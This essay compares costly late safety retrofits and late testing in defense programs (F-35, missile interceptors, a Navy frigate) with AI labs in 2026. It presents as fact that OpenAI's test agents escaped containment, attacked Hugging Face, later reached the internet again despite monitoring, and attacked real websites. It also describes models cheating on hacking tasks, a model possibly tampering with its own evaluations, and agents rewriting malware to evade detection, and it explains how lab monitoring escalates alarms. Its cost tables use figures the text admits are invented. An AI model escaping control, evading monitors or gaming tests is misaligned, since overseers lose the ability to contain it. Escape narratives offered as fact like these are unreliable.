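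OpenAI has moved some of its safeguards to earlier stages of development. It credits Astra's better behavior to work at several stages, from "pre-training interventions" to more careful grading during later training. When OpenAI tempted the models to cheat on very difficult hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't report the effect of pretraining separately, so it's unclear how much the early work contributed.

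### Restricting or withholding a model

When Astra was nearly ready, OpenAI decided to release it without giving everyone its full abilities. A small group of testers would be the first to use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and more defenders would get access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers riskier.

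Developers can impose such limits quickly, and customers bear most of the burden. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. The safeguards could also interrupt long-running tasks and work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. These disruptions don't appear as a safety expense in OpenAI's accounts, but they are part of B in the formula.

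Restricting customers does not change how a model behaves in the developer's own research. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, made this point after the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it wanted development to be safe whether a model was inside the company or in users' hands. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model, which was due in October, while Beaumont described the decision as a delay.

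Withholding a model before release costs less than withdrawing it afterwards. The company loses expected sales and some of what it spent on training, but its customers continue using the previous version. If OpenAI had discovered the same faults two months after release, businesses would already have built products on the model and would have had to test and adjust those products again.

### OpenAI's retrofits in 2026

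In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then had to strengthen its safeguards while training its next models, and its account of that work is the most detailed public description so far of a large AI retrofit.

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. A separate problem arose on August 7. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that Astra had performed so well in tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards during development. Astra had played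 no part in the July attack, but OpenAI paused any work with the model that did not yet meet the company's new security requirements.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Began the two-week pause in reinforcement learning |
| August 7 | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new requirements |
| August 18 | Said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
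| August 28 | Restarted that run, but held back some smaller ones |
| Early September | Began releasing Astra |
| September 25 | Announced a second pause in training |
| September 28 | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 23 | Published an account of its hardened training environment and of resuming frontier training |

The safeguards around the released model were fairly easy to apply to all customers, but the research environment took more work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff had to review each research workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume. Some needed further changes, and a "significant number" of those involving Astra were still waiting in mid-August to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first. The process was much more like the F-35 depots than a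 software update, because each of the N workloads had its own migration cost and idle time. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

The company also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, the activities it considered riskiest. Some training and other uses of models with tools had gone unmonitored. The new system covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. Like Anthropic's lower-compute filter, it first runs simple detectors on the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to systems that need more compute. If it finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes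 that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Inference means running a model rather than updating its weights, and reinforcement learning involves a great deal of it. The overhead is a smaller share of the company's total compute, and would be 5 percent if monitored inference were a quarter of that total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute is monitored inference, and quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company will not pass the cost on to customers.

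Despite these measures, an agent in testing again reached the internet without permission on September 20. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had confirmed a repair and carried out more simulated attacks. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff needed another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. It also reports that OpenAI would start new training runs instead of resuming the old ones, to remove the model's tendency to misbehave. Forkast is a weaker source than the other outlets. If its report is right, OpenAI was giving up training it had already paid for, as well as time.

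Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to pause training again as new problems emerge. The company has also begun to argue for doing more safety work beforehand. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning.

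### A rough estimate of the cost

OpenAI has not put a dollar figure on any of this. The calculation below uses its two published numbers, the two-week pause and the 20 percent overhead. It assumes that the second pause lasted four weeks, the time between the announcement and the October account of resuming training, which may be too long. The dollar amounts, the other durations, the number of engineers and the half of the paused computers that OpenAI could put to other use are all invented.

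| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First pause | 2 weeks × $50 million × half idle | $50 million |
| Largest run on hold after that | 3 weeks × $20 million × half idle | $30 million |
| Workloads waiting for migration | 6 weeks × $10 million × half idle | $30 million |
| Second pause | 4 weeks × $50 million × half idle | $100 million |
| Monitoring until the end of November | 11 weeks × $40 million × 20% | $88 million |
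| Engineering | 300 people × 3 months × $50,000 | $45 million |
| Late release of Astra | 3 weeks × $50 million in lost profit | $150 million |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | 6 weeks × $25 million in lost profit | $150 million |
| Total | | $643 million |

The total means little, since other inputs could easily halve or double it. The ratio of pause costs to monitoring costs is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the dollar amounts. If monitoring costs 20 percent as much as the computation it covers, a one-week pause that leaves all the computers idle costs as much as five weeks of monitoring. If half the computers can be used for other work, the pause costs as much as two and a half weeks of monitoring. Over a few months, interruptions can therefore easily cost more than monitoring, as they do in the table. But monitoring continues after the pauses end, and at $8 million a week it would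 cost $416 million over a full year, about twice the $210 million of idle computing.

OpenAI would have had to pay for the engineers and the 20 percent overhead even if it had built its monitoring before it needed it. The clearest cost of doing the work late is the idle computers. It is less clear whether starting late caused GPT-6.1 Astra's delay, because building the safeguards first might have held up the model for just as long, unless other engineers could have built them while it was still in training. The loss on Astra is mostly the cost of a test that worked as intended before the model's public release.

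The table also leaves out competition. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said in late November that its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. That disadvantage is real if customers or researchers leave during a pause, but OpenAI was arguing for common rules and had a reason to stress it.

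### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic went through a comparable change more smoothly. Its policy at the time required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model might help people with fairly modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic began building the filters for these protections before it had to use them. It published the Constitutional Classifiers research in January 2025 and switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had managed this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

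The company called the cost reasonable but gave no dollar figure. Running costs probably don't explain the difference between the two cases. If the filters Anthropic switched on in May resembled those it had published in January, their overhead was about the same percentage as that of OpenAI's monitoring. Both companies acted as a precaution, without knowing for certain that their models had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had filters ready to turn on, while OpenAI had to stop work until it could move that work somewhere safer.

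Preparation can't explain the whole difference, because the two companies were solving different problems. Anthropic needed to stop outsiders from getting dangerous advice, mainly by checking their exchanges with the model. OpenAI was responding to an attack, and had to contain its own agents across a large research operation while still training them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, but we can't tell from this what a containment failure like OpenAI's would have cost it.

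Anthropic also warned that the costs might not stay reasonable for more capable models. As an example, it cited a report by the research organization RAND on protecting model weights from the world's most capable state hackers. RAND judged that level of security "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer that needs such protection can't get it just by starting early or by paying more to add it later. Until somebody works out how to provide it, the developer can restrict the model, withhold it or accept the risk.

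## Test results that arrive after the decision to field

When Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025, it didn't know whether Claude Opus 4, its newest model, was dangerous enough to need them. A laboratory trial that might have helped answer that question began a month later. Its results came out the following February, too late to change how Anthropic released Opus 4 and after the company had released several stronger models.

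### When a test can change a decision

Let T be the time from the day a model is ready for testing to the day testers report a result. Let W be the time from that same starting day to the model's release, and G the time from its release to that of a stronger model. A test can change the release only if

T ≤ W

If T is longer than W, people use the model for T − W before anyone knows the result. The developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. But once T exceeds W + G, the result is for a model that is no longer the developer's best, and someone has to guess how far it applies to the newer one.

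Suppose that a company releases each model three weeks after finishing it and brings out a stronger one every twelve weeks.

| Test | T | Use before the result | Stronger models released by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | 1 week | None | 0 |
| Study of experts using the model | 8 weeks | 5 weeks | 0 |
| Laboratory trial | 34 weeks | 31 weeks | 2 |

Only the automated questions can delay the release. The company could gain time by testing unfinished versions of the model, as Anthropic did while training Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Those versions had different strengths, so Anthropic counted the best score any of them got. But W shrinks again if it ends at the first internal use instead of the public release.

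A test that finishes on time can affect the decision to release a model only if at least one possible result would lead the company to decide differently.

### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

The US defense against long-range missiles is an example of negative W, meaning that fielding came before the test. Each interceptor has a booster rocket and a kill vehicle, which separates in space and steers itself into an incoming warhead. The kill vehicle and warhead can meet at a combined speed of 10 kilometers per second.

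To meet the President's 2004 deadline, the Missile Defense Agency developed, tested and produced the system all at once. It put the first interceptor in its silo with little of the reliability data it would normally have had. According to GAO, the agency's director told Congress in 2011 that the interceptors were "more akin to prototypes than production representative missiles". The kill vehicle's engineers had focused more on making it work than on how a factory would build it. They changed the design almost continuously, so the delivered vehicles differed from one another, and a successful test of one was weaker evidence about the rest.

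The decision to field this version looks better in hindsight than it did in 2004. Interceptors hit their targets in tests in 2006, 2007 and 2008. But testing and manufacturing also exposed questionable parts, and GAO estimated that refurbishing each early interceptor would cost $14 million to $24 million.

The rush also created the need for a second version. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a post on the specialist blog Mostly Missile Defense, the agency had built the first kill vehicle with obsolescent parts to meet the deadline. In 2004 it approved production of a replacement, the CE-II, before finishing development of the original. It began installing interceptors with the new kill vehicle in 2008, the year it had hoped to test one in flight. Ground tests then revealed problems with the inertial measurement unit, which senses the vehicle's motion, and engineers had to redesign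 it.

The flight test finally took place in January 2010 and failed because the manufacturer had left out a lockwire, a wire that keeps a fastener from coming loose. In the next attempt, that December, the kill vehicle reached the target and identified the most dangerous object but failed to hit it. Investigators traced the miss to the design of the inertial measurement unit. They also concluded that ground tests could not reproduce the kill vehicle's operating conditions, so more of them might not have found the fault. By then, the agency had been installing the new interceptors for more than two years.

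The agency halted deliveries, but it let the contractor continue making components that could not have caused the failure. It also planned upgrades to five older interceptors, partly to keep the production line going. GAO had warned that a program committed to production would face this pressure, because stopping work is expensive even when a test has found a serious problem.

GAO added up what the agency had spent or expected to spend on flight tests to show that the CE-II worked.

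| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Failed test, January 2010 | $236 million |
| Failed test, December 2010 | $240 million |
| Planned flight of the new design without an intercept | $141 million |
| Planned third attempt at an intercept | $269 million |
| Failure reviews | $91 million |
| Total, allowing for rounding | $976 million |

GAO gave Congress the increase from $236 million to about $1 billion as an example of the harm done by concurrency. Much of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because a program that tested before production could have had the same two failures and then paid for the same investigations and extra flights. Early production more clearly added the cost of retrofitting ten finished interceptors, at about $18 million each, and of interrupting the production line. It also left the military with interceptors it could not be sure would work. GAO expected commanders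 to wait until at least fiscal year 2013, four years longer than planned, for the evidence they needed to declare the CE-II operational.

A CE-II interceptor first hit a target in June 2014, about ten years after the agency had approved production. The Pentagon planned to replace the older kill vehicles with the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, but cancelled that program in 2019 because of technical problems. It then turned to an entirely new missile, the Next Generation Interceptor, and chose Lockheed Martin to develop it in 2024. Deliveries were due to begin toward the end of the decade, and the older interceptors were to remain in service in Alaska and California in the meantime.

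### The laboratory biology trial

AI developers can run some tests in hours, but those tests have become less informative. In February 2026 Anthropic said its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, which left it in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". It could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, but it couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was high either, because a model that answers questions about viruses may be of little help to someone trying to grow one.

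The obvious next step is to test whether a model helps people with laboratory work. Anthropic tried this with eight people in 2024, according to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The model made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The procedures were basic and the group was tiny, so Anthropic helped sponsor a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

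*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes that trial. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

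The participants worked alone in four-hour sessions for eight weeks, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Their five tasks represented the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the procedures, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

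Very few people in either group completed the core tasks.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The result was four people against five, which is no meaningful difference. AI users did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding compared with 55.3 percent of the others, though chance could explain that gap. They also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

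The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It may also have underestimated what a determined person could do, since two-fifths of the AI users never uploaded a picture to a model, and participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

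The trial also failed to keep up with new model releases. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier models launched during its eight weeks. Participants using AI got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Hong and colleagues dated their paper February 18, 2026, 34 weeks after the first session and almost six months after the last. By then, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.6, which no participant had used.

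Setting up the trial had taken four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which is not much for a frontier developer, and according to the METR post, a shortage of skilled staff is a greater obstacle than money. Future trials should be faster because the team has worked out the methods, but eight weeks in the laboratory would still be longer than the usual gap between finishing a model and releasing it.

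Late results can still improve the next decision. This trial showed how often beginners succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and future trials can use that baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that respondents' forecasts of biological risk fell within a noticeably narrower range once they had seen the result and each other's estimates. Respondents estimated that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

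### How much time evaluators get

According to the METR post, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside evaluators interviewed in mid-2026 said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not say how many, so the report does not show that most evaluators had such short windows.

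Evaluators have little time to test a model, and limits on access reduce it further. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can run a large test. Harder tests also need more computing power and more expensive material. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a test in which models would exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

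Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. An evaluator who needs another three weeks can ask for them but cannot insist, and has to stay on good terms with the company to get access to the next model.

Staff inside the companies are short of time too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, says that employees used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations "under time pressure". A misaligned model in that position could tamper with the tests meant to catch it. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. But it warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

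Outside review of a developer's reasoning can take longer than the tests. Soon after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026) posted a review of the report on May 8, about three months after the model's release. METR found significant problems with the rigor of the analysis and concluded that it did not adequately support Anthropic's claim. This doesn't mean that the risk was high, but anyone deciding in February whether to rely on the model had only Anthropic's argument. By May, Anthropic already had a much stronger model, Mythos Preview.

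Earlier testing would help, though perhaps not enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training because a misaligned model could do harm even then. In cases like the attack on Hugging Face, testing would have to happen before a model first runs with access to anything it could damage.

### Acting on an unclear result

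A developer that has to decide without a clear test result can add safeguards as a precaution, or release the model without them and watch for trouble. The safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary, but a developer that relies on watching may learn of a danger only after someone has exploited it.

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 about which models to give stricter protections shows how unclear the evidence can be. Besides its quick tests, the company had run a trial in which people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives average scores of 25 percent for people with only the internet and 63 percent for those who also had Claude Opus 4, though every plan contained critical errors. The 2.53-fold improvement was just under the 2.8-fold threshold Anthropic had set for the stricter protections, but the 63 percent had a margin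 of error of 13 percentage points. That margin alone means the true improvement could be anywhere from about 2-fold to 3-fold. Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model whose users had scored 42 percent.

A little arithmetic shows why precaution can make sense even when danger is unlikely. Let q be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm the safeguards would prevent if it is, and K the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if

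q × H > K

In an invented example, the safeguards cost $100 million a year and would prevent an average of $20 billion a year in harm if the model were dangerous. They are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.5 percent. Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives roughly a 2.5 percent chance that AI multiplies success on a typical task by more than 2.62. If an increase that large would make a model dangerous, that chance is above the 0.5 percent threshold, and the trial could not have justified removing the safeguards even if its results had arrived on time.

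Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial with Opus 4.6 because it already required the stricter protections for any model at least as capable as Opus 4. It reserved expensive trials for weaker models whose status was in doubt. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it means nobody knows how well people would have done on that trial with Opus 4.6, which matters if a stronger model also needs stronger safeguards.

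The arithmetic leaves out the legitimate users whom the filter blocks. A filter that can't tell a vaccine researcher from a weapon maker will stop both, and researchers are much more common. Anthropic later retrained the filter on its Fable 5 model, and Forkast reports that this cut the number of harmless biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The size of the cut suggests that the earlier filter had caught many ordinary questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Even after the change, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research.

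Releasing a model first and monitoring it afterward avoids that burden. The METR post accepts this approach for a model that stays on the developer's servers, if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result. A few months of higher risk may then be tolerable. The post does not accept the approach for releases that the developer can't reverse, such as open weights, or where the possible harm in those months is too great.

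The approach also requires the developer to monitor how its models are used. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its biological filters had not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

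Anthropic had a model search the old transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which testers deliberately sought harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. In February the company raised its assessment of the risk from very low to low, and acknowledged that similar problems it did not know about were more likely.

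A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, cites Anthropic's own account of an April 2026 incident in which one of its models acted outside an evaluation. The incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during the evaluations in question and attacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic's search did find the problem, but monitoring is a poor substitute for earlier testing if nobody checks the records until another company discloses a failure.

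### What evidence from use can show

Supporters of early release can reasonably reply that real use produces evidence that no test could. Volunteers in a laboratory do not behave like criminals, and outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a new model most useful. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. A pre-release test might have shown that a model could rewrite malware, but not that the group had built a working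 operation around that ability, or whom it was attacking. Anthropic used these cases to improve its safeguards.

But developers gained this knowledge from attacks that harmed real organizations. The same group stole email from at least eight organizations, and a criminal group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. Society can absorb some thefts like these while developers learn from them. Learning about pandemic weapons the same way could mean waiting for the first release of a virus.

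A good record is also weak evidence about rare events. If nobody in a sample of n people does something, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in n similar people would do it. Even if Anthropic's search was perfect and none of the 50,000 contractors misused the unfiltered models, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 17,000. At that rate, about 600 people would misuse a service with ten million similar users. The contractors may also differ from the public, since few people who want to build a weapon apply for jobs rating chatbot answers.

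The problem is much worse for catastrophes. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, the first sees a 99 percent chance of a year without a catastrophe and the second a 99.99 percent chance, so such a year gives neither much reason to change their mind. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one per century, they would need to observe about 300 years without a catastrophe, with the models staying the same throughout.

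Developers can learn faster by looking for the steps that come before an attack, such as attempts to get past a filter or requests for help with a dangerous experiment, because these are much more common than attacks. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new general-purpose jailbreak, and its bounty program had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company also found five cases in 2026 of researchers using its models for biology that could have helped someone develop weapons. It banned accounts in response.

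Even then, the company did not know whether it had stopped an attack. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because work that leads to a vaccine can also help someone engineer a pathogen. It acted because of what might happen if the research was not legitimate. A developer can track whether such cases become more common, but only among users of its own service. It has no record of what people do with open-weight models they download and run themselves.

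## Requirements that change while a system is being built

Nobody knows everything about a system when they write its requirements, so some requirements need to change as people learn more. But changing one line of the requirements can affect hundreds of drawings, tests and contracts. If production has begun, it can also affect units on the factory floor.

### How one change spreads

Suppose a navy decides that a ship it is designing needs a more powerful radar. The radar uses more electricity, so the engineers choose larger generators. These are heavier and produce more heat, so the engineers also have to alter the hull structure and the cooling pipes. The supplier of the old generators wants compensation, the test results for them no longer apply, and shipyard workers may have to cut open compartments they have already finished.

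A crude formula gives an idea of how much redrawing this involves. Let n be the number of drawings that the change affects directly, and r the average number of further drawings that engineers must revise each time they revise one. If r is below 1, the total number of revisions is

n + nr + nr² + … = n / (1 − r)

If each revision to a drawing causes an average of 0.5 further revisions, a change that directly affects 10 drawings leads to 20 revisions in total. If the average is 0.9, the same change leads to 100. The average tends to rise as more drawings are finished, because more of them depend on one another. If it reaches 1, each round of revisions creates at least as much work as the last, and the revisions never end.

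Redrawing is also the cheapest part. The costs below are invented, and the change is the same in every row.

| When the change arrives | Redrawing | Supplier contracts | Repeated tests | Two half-built ships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early design | $1 million | None | None | None | $1 million |
| After suppliers have signed | $3 million | $5 million | None | None | $8 million |
| After testing | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million | None | $20 million |
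| During construction | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million | $60 million | $80 million |

Dropping a requirement late can be expensive for the same reasons. A smaller generator also needs new drawings and tests, and by then the navy has paid for much of the work on the larger one.

Some effects appear only years later. The F-35 needs more electrical power and cooling than its planners projected, and further upgrades will add to the demand. GAO reported in September 2025 that the engine has to work harder as a result, which shortens its life. Program officials estimate that the extra wear has added $38 billion to the fleet's lifetime cost.

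### Learning or retreat

Some requirements change because of new information, such as a new threat or a test result. Others change because the program has missed a target or is about to. An auditor can usually tell which reason is more likely by asking who requested the change, when, and what evidence they had at the time.

| Question | Suggests learning | Suggests retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Users, testers or outside reviewers | The managers or contractor who had to meet the target |
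| When? | Before anyone expected a miss | After a miss, or after a forecast of one |
| What evidence came first? | A finding about the threat, the users' needs or the technology | Only the news that work was late or over budget |

The answers can conflict. A missed target may be good evidence that the target was impossible, and lowering it may then be the right decision. Anthropic extended an evaluation deadline that it had just missed. The timing makes this look like a retreat, but the company's argument against rushed evaluations would have been just as good a month earlier. It also helps to ask whether the change makes the person responsible for the target look better or worse, since few managers who want to escape a target replace it with a harder one.

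### The F-35's Block 4 upgrade

The F-35's Block 4 upgrade began mainly because new threats had emerged since the Pentagon set the aircraft's original requirements in 2000. The Pentagon wanted new weapons, better radar and other improvements to deal with them. In 2018 the program planned to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026.

The program then added some capabilities and removed others. *F-35 Fighter Program Faces Further Delays*, a National Guard Association news item, describes Block 4 as more than 75 enhancements, though this count may not be comparable to GAO's. Block 4's estimated cost rose 56 percent, from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion, by 2021. GAO attributed the growth to the expanded scope, delays, upgrades to laboratories and testing, and the lack of a sound business case. The Pentagon had not updated the estimate by September 2025.

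In 2023 the program office began to reconsider which capabilities it could deliver. A review commissioned by the Pentagon concluded in 2024 that many would not reach the fleet until the mid-2030s, partly because of technical difficulty. Officials now plan to complete a smaller Block 4 in 2031 at the earliest, five years after the full version was originally due.

F-35 program officials are cutting the list of Block 4 capabilities for several reasons. They are removing some capabilities that no longer meet the military's needs and postponing others that depend on an upgraded engine, which better planning might have revealed sooner. They are also limiting the list to what they can deliver by 2031, and they acknowledge that the result does not meet the intent of the original Block 4. In May 2025 they could not give GAO a list of the approved capabilities, so it was impossible to tell which cuts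 reflected a better understanding of the military's needs and which were a retreat from the original goals.

### Aircraft accepted without combat software

Many Block 4 capabilities need Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of hardware and software that gives the F-35 a faster processor and more memory. Lockheed expected to start delivering combat-capable aircraft with TR-3 in 2026, about three years late. The processor's design was immature, so its supplier delivered too few units, with defects. A new set of sensors was also late. Test pilots found that the software did not start up reliably and had problems with the radar and cockpit displays.

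Lockheed continued building aircraft while it worked on these faults. The military services refused to take aircraft without working TR-3, so Lockheed parked them at its own facilities. In July 2024, because more than 100 aircraft could end up parked, the program office agreed to accept them provisionally, although they could not be used in combat. It had accepted 174 by May 2025, and the services used them for training.

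Accepting F-35s before they were ready for combat was a retreat from the original requirement, since no one had found that the services needed fewer combat aircraft. It was probably still better than leaving the aircraft parked, because pilots could train and Lockheed could keep working on the software. The program office withheld about $5 million per aircraft for the shortfall, or about 6 percent of the $89 million that an F-35A cost in 2019. The total for all 174 aircraft was roughly $870 million. Lockheed can recover part of the money by meeting certain conditions, such as showing that the weapons work.

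All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. GAO names TR-3 as the main cause, along with shortages of other parts. In February 2025 the final stage of the production line was short of more than 4,000 parts, twice the historical average, and more than 1,600 of these shortages involved TR-3 hardware. The program still planned for high production, putting Lockheed's maximum capacity at 156 aircraft a year, although the company had been unable to meet a demand for 153.

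The program office had tried to prevent late deliveries by paying Lockheed extra for aircraft delivered on time. But the contract for lots 12 to 14 let Lockheed earn part of the fee for an aircraft up to 60 days late, and the company earned a large share of the money for lots 13 and 14 despite its delays. For lots 15 to 17, contract officials expected Lockheed to miss most of the on-time fee because of TR-3. The program office changed the contract so that the company could earn some of the money for other work. More than $100 million went to software laboratories, and more than $100 million went to TR-3 repairs and hardware, the new sensors, and test equipment.

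The program office can fairly say that this money went toward addressing the causes of the delays. But the office changed the target once it knew that Lockheed would miss it, and a contractor that expects this to happen again has less reason to deliver on time. GAO recommended that the Pentagon reconsider how it uses such fees and evaluate whether Lockheed can deliver the planned number of aircraft. The Pentagon fully accepted four of the audit's six recommendations and partly accepted the other two.

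GAO completed its next annual audit of F-35 production and modernization on June 25, 2026, but the Pentagon blocked its publication. *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said the audit contained controlled unclassified information, a label for material that is not secret but has restricted circulation. Congress's four defense committees received the audit. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) reported in September that the British government, which also flies the aircraft, had not. The public therefore has no newer GAO audit showing whether TR-3 met its 2026 date or which capabilities remain in Block 4 after the cuts.

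### The Constellation frigate

The US Navy tried to avoid this kind of trouble with its Constellation-class frigate by requiring bidders to adapt an existing design. In April 2020 it chose the shipbuilder Fincantieri Marinette Marine, which offered a version of a frigate already in service with the Italian and French navies. The Navy planned to buy at least 20 ships and to use weapons and sensors from its other programs wherever possible.

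Fincantieri adapted the design extensively, lengthening and widening the hull. GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) finds that, of five main parts of the propulsion system, only the gas turbine was unchanged from the Italian ship. The motors and diesel generators became more powerful, and the reduction gear and propellers were new. The machinery control system needed about 95 percent new software. According to a press report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Constellation (FFG-62) and FF(X) Class Frigate Programs* (2026), the two designs had once shared about 85 percent of their features, but by 2024 less than 15 percent. That figure comes from an unnamed source, so it is only a rough guide.

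Fincantieri began building the first ship in August 2022. Leading commercial shipbuilders finish the functional design, which fixes the structure and the routes of pipes, cables and other systems, before they start building. The Navy had certified that this design was complete, but by GAO's standard it was not. By February 2024, the Navy had approved only 168 of 511 functional design documents. Fincantieri needed the rest approved to complete the three-dimensional model from which it prepared instructions for its workers. By September 2023, it had finished 3.6 percent of the ship instead of the scheduled 35.5 percent.

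The Navy's way of measuring progress obscured the problem. The Navy counted a document as at least half complete once Fincantieri had submitted it, even if the document was largely empty. In August 2023 the program reported that the functional design was 92 percent complete. In December 2024, after adopting a stricter measure that GAO had recommended, it reported 70 percent. The change easily passes the auditor's test because an outside reviewer asked for it and it made the program look worse.

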